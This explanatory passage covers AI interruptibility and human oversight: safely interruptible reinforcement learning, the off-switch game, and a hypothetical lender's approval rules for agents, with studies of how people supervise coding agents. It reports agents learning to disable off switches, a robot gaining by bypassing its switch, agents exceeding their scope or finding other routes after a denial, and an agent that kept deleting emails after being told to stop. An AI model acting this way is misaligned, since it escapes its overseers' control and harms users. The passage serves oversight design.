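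The person was right to rescue the robot, and the rewards suited the task, but the robot learned the wrong behaviour because its learning process treated the rescues as part of the task. An agent might learn to disable its off button in the same way.

Graham and colleagues say this robot inspired their work, but they describe Orseau and Armstrong's concern differently, as a fear that human intervention would bias an agent towards what an analyst already believes is best. That fear is closer to Miettinen's objection than to the warehouse example, where the interruptions move the robot away from what the person wants.

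Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

- π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action a after a history h.
- I(h) is 1 if somebody has pressed the button and 0 otherwise (values in between are also possible).
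- θ is the probability that pressing the button works.
- π_INT is the behaviour that an interruption imposes, such as standing still.

An agent is safely interruptible if, for every I and π_INT, there is some way of raising θ towards 1 over time such that

V(π*) − V(π) → 0

Here V is the expected future reward, calculated from the situations the interrupted agent has reached but assuming no further interruptions, and π* is the best policy. In other words, however often people have interrupted the agent, it learns to act optimally, as if nobody would interrupt it again.

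Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets how fast estimates change, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The maximum covers all actions a′ available in s′. Another method, Sarsa, uses the same formula but replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next.

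Suppose that once a robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0, and later rewards count in full. Q-learning assigns a value of 1 to going outside because it uses the value of the best next action, even when a person forces the robot to shut down. Sarsa includes the forced shutdowns in its estimate and gets 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for staying indoors. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa update with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

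The proofs in "Safely Interruptible Agents" require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the stop button can't work every time from the start. One schedule that meets this condition sets θ, the probability that a button press works, to 1 − c/log t after t steps, with c no greater than 1. If c is 1, about 14% of presses still fail after a thousand steps and 7% after a million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the agent less chance to explore. Few people would accept an emergency stop that fails this often, so the proofs are better read as a result about learning than as a design for a stop button.

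The result also assumes that the designer chose the right rewards, and Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether every learning method can be corrected as easily as Sarsa. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers several agents that learn at the same time and that people can interrupt separately.

### Scoring models that learn from overrides

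The hypothetical lender's points system doesn't have this problem. If a loan officer overrides a refusal, the system still deducts 40 points for a missed payment when it scores the next applicant. Orseau and Armstrong note that the problem arises only while an agent keeps learning, and most scoring models don't learn from individual overrides.

However, some organisations use human decisions to train later versions of a model. Paco Nathan described active learning in a talk at a conference that O'Reilly co-presented. In this approach, a model passes uncertain or risky cases to experts, and developers use the experts' decisions to improve the model.

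Suppose the lender retrains its model every year on repayment records. Last year, 100 applicants who qualified for a loan had disputed an entry in their files. Officers put 50 of these loans on hold to check the entries, and those applicants borrowed elsewhere. Of the other 50, 45 repaid, a rate of 90%. If the lender's database lists every loan on hold as "not repaid", the repayment rate in the training data for all 100 is 45%. A model that takes disputes as an input would then learn to refuse people who exercised their right to dispute an entry, just as the robot learned to stay indoors.

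Leaving the 50 held loans out of the training data may not solve the problem. If officers held the most doubtful cases, the remaining 50 applicants repay more reliably than the whole group would have. Orseau and Armstrong likewise warn that removing interrupted histories can introduce bias. The lender should record holds separately from defaults and shouldn't use whether somebody disputed an entry as a feature.

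If the lender instead trains its model to predict what officers decide, the model will learn their habits and prejudices. Graham and colleagues had this kind of bias in mind.

### Whether a machine should defer to its reviewer

Even if interruptions don't distort what a machine learns, it may do better by preventing them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a machine designed to serve a person has a reason to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action with value U for the person, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

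1. Act at once, which is worth U.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. Announce the action and wait. The person then allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

They measure the robot's incentive to wait by comparing waiting with the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[p(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is an expected value, and p(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U. If the person allows every good action and stops every bad one, Δ is never negative. It is positive if, given the robot's information, the action could be good or bad, because the person's choice then gives the robot information it lacked.

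To see how this depends on the reviewer, suppose the lender's software is about to refuse a loan because of a disputed missed payment. The refusal is worth +10 if the record of the missed payment is right and −10 if it is false. The record has a 0.6 probability of being right.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting for a reviewer who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
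- Waiting for a reviewer who errs with probability e is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

| Reviewer | Error rate | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the record with a bank statement | 0.1 | 5 |
| Confirms every refusal | 0.4 | 2 |
| Sees only "28, refuse" and guesses | 0.5 | 1 |

If a reviewer's error rate is 0.4, waiting for the review is worth no more than acting without it. A reviewer who confirms every refusal has this error rate, because 40% of the records are false, so the review achieves nothing. Guessing is worse than having no review. A clear account of where the record came from is worth 3 per case if it reduces a reviewer's error rate from 0.4 to 0.1. If each review also takes staff time worth 1, it is worthwhile only if the reviewer's error rate is below 0.3.

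The software's confidence also affects whether it waits for a reviewer. If the probability that the record is right were 0.95, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so a reviewer who erred more than 5% of the time would do more harm than good. But if the software estimates 0.95 when the true probability is 0.6, it will bypass reviewers who would have improved the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfident machines are difficult to correct and underconfident ones ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a machine dealing with a person who isn't fully rational will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

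Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler couldn't understand what was wrong with its driving. A lender might use the same argument to remove reviewers who make many mistakes. But a loan officer's error rate depends heavily on what the lender shows her, so the lender should first find out how well she does when she is shown the relevant evidence.

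The game assumes that the robot's only aim is the person's benefit, that waiting does not reduce that benefit, that the game is played once, and that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. The lender's calculation also assumes that somebody knows the reviewer's error rate. In the game, the person who controls the switch is also the one whose benefit counts, whereas at the lender the officer controls the switch and a mistaken refusal harms the applicant. If the lender counted only its own losses, it might value a false refusal at −1 instead of −10 and conclude that no review was needed.

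Today's scoring software doesn't make this calculation, but a manager deciding which recommendations an officer should review can.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to run code or send messages. It may take dozens of actions, whereas an officer reviewing a score has only one output to check. At the hypothetical lender, an agent built on a language model might read an application, ask for a bank statement, correct an entry and send the notice.

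In software for building agents, an "interrupt" can be a pause that lasts until somebody answers. Oracle's *Interrupts & human-in-the-loop* gives the example of a person approving a $2 million purchase order. Like the interactive algorithms that Graham and colleagues wanted to improve on, this software waits for a human. Developers can limit the waiting by having the agent ask only in higher-risk cases, as Oracle's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes.

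A lender could decide when to require approval by asking whether an action can be undone, how many people it affects and what it might cost.

| Agent's action | Can the lender undo it? | Who is affected | Possible cost | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the application | Nothing to undo | One applicant | Little, if access is limited to her file | Allow |
| Correct an entry | Yes, if it keeps the old one | One applicant | A wrong score | Allow, but show the officer before scoring |
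| Order a credit report | No | One applicant | 5 euros | Allow up to 20 euros per application |
| Send a refusal | No, only correct it later | One applicant | She may lose the home she wanted to buy | Ask an officer |
| Change the threshold | Yes, but decisions already sent stand | All applicants | Many wrong decisions | Ask the manager responsible for risk |
| Delete documents | No | One applicant | Loss of evidence for an appeal | Never allow |

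*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that an agent should carry out low-risk actions automatically, need approval for risky ones, and be barred from some actions entirely. It would also confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting, and developers could undo its mistakes by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

Permissions alone don't keep an agent to its task. Some software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within the workspace they were given. At the lender, an agent with permission to edit one applicant's file might correct the record of a missed payment and then change her recorded income because two documents disagreed. The same study notes that agents are designed to look for another way to complete a task when a person denies a request. If an officer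 doesn't let the agent email a refusal letter, the lender also has to stop it from posting the letter in the applicant's online account.

### How people use approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, which would put them over the loop in Graham and colleagues' sense.

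People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone without technical knowledge could notice that an agent is stuck but would find it harder to correct its work. The data don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or failed to interrupt when they should have. Claude itself classified the reasons for the interruptions.

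The average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may therefore intervene less because an agent needs less help, not because they have stopped paying attention.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other organisations had built on its models, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed a person's approval, people would have to review about four of every 500. Nearly half of all the actions examined were in software engineering, though, and an agent that writes to loan applicants would probably take irreversible actions more often.

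People who have to approve everything pay little attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to perform an action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the company also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

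An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. These figures come from the company that makes the product, and the testers were not risking their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error in the off-switch game, they assume that people err less when more is at stake. But the testers erred more as requests accumulated over a session, even though the command was clearly dangerous. A lender that measures an officer's error rate on her first ten files of the day will underestimate her error rate on the last ten.

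Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work, but only 3% of its individual requests. People may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or they may have stronger preferences about plans. Either way, the lender could ask an officer to approve a plan such as "check the disputed payment and correct the record if the bank statement confirms that she paid" before the agent starts.

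The wording of a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do. An officer who can't judge "set field 7 to 0" can judge "This removes the missed payment and raises the score from 28 to 68. You can undo it until the decision goes out." *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests stating in the request whether people can reverse the action.

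Most of this evidence comes from programmers, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or blocked every action, and a second had a model review the actions. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

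Setting rules gave people less protection. The third group, which set the rules, blocked a share of unrequested actions about 20 percentage points lower than the group that approved each action, and about 14 points lower than the automated review. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent made a request. Participants in this group had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

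The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which feature caused the results. But the results suggest that lay people shouldn't have to write the rules alone. A lender could make "never" the default for deleting documents and explain why, instead of offering an officer three equal choices.

The person who gives approval should also have no incentive to approve without checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the reviewer be someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's output. For example, an officer with a daily target for completed files shouldn't approve the agent's refusals.

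Telling an agent to stop doesn't always work. Yan describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. To meet the AI Act's requirement for a safe stop, a lender would need a control outside the language model, for example one that cuts off the agent's access to email and customer files.

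If the lender cuts off access after the agent has sent a refusal letter but before it has saved the reasons, nobody can explain the refusal to the applicant. The software should therefore save the reasons before it sends the letter.
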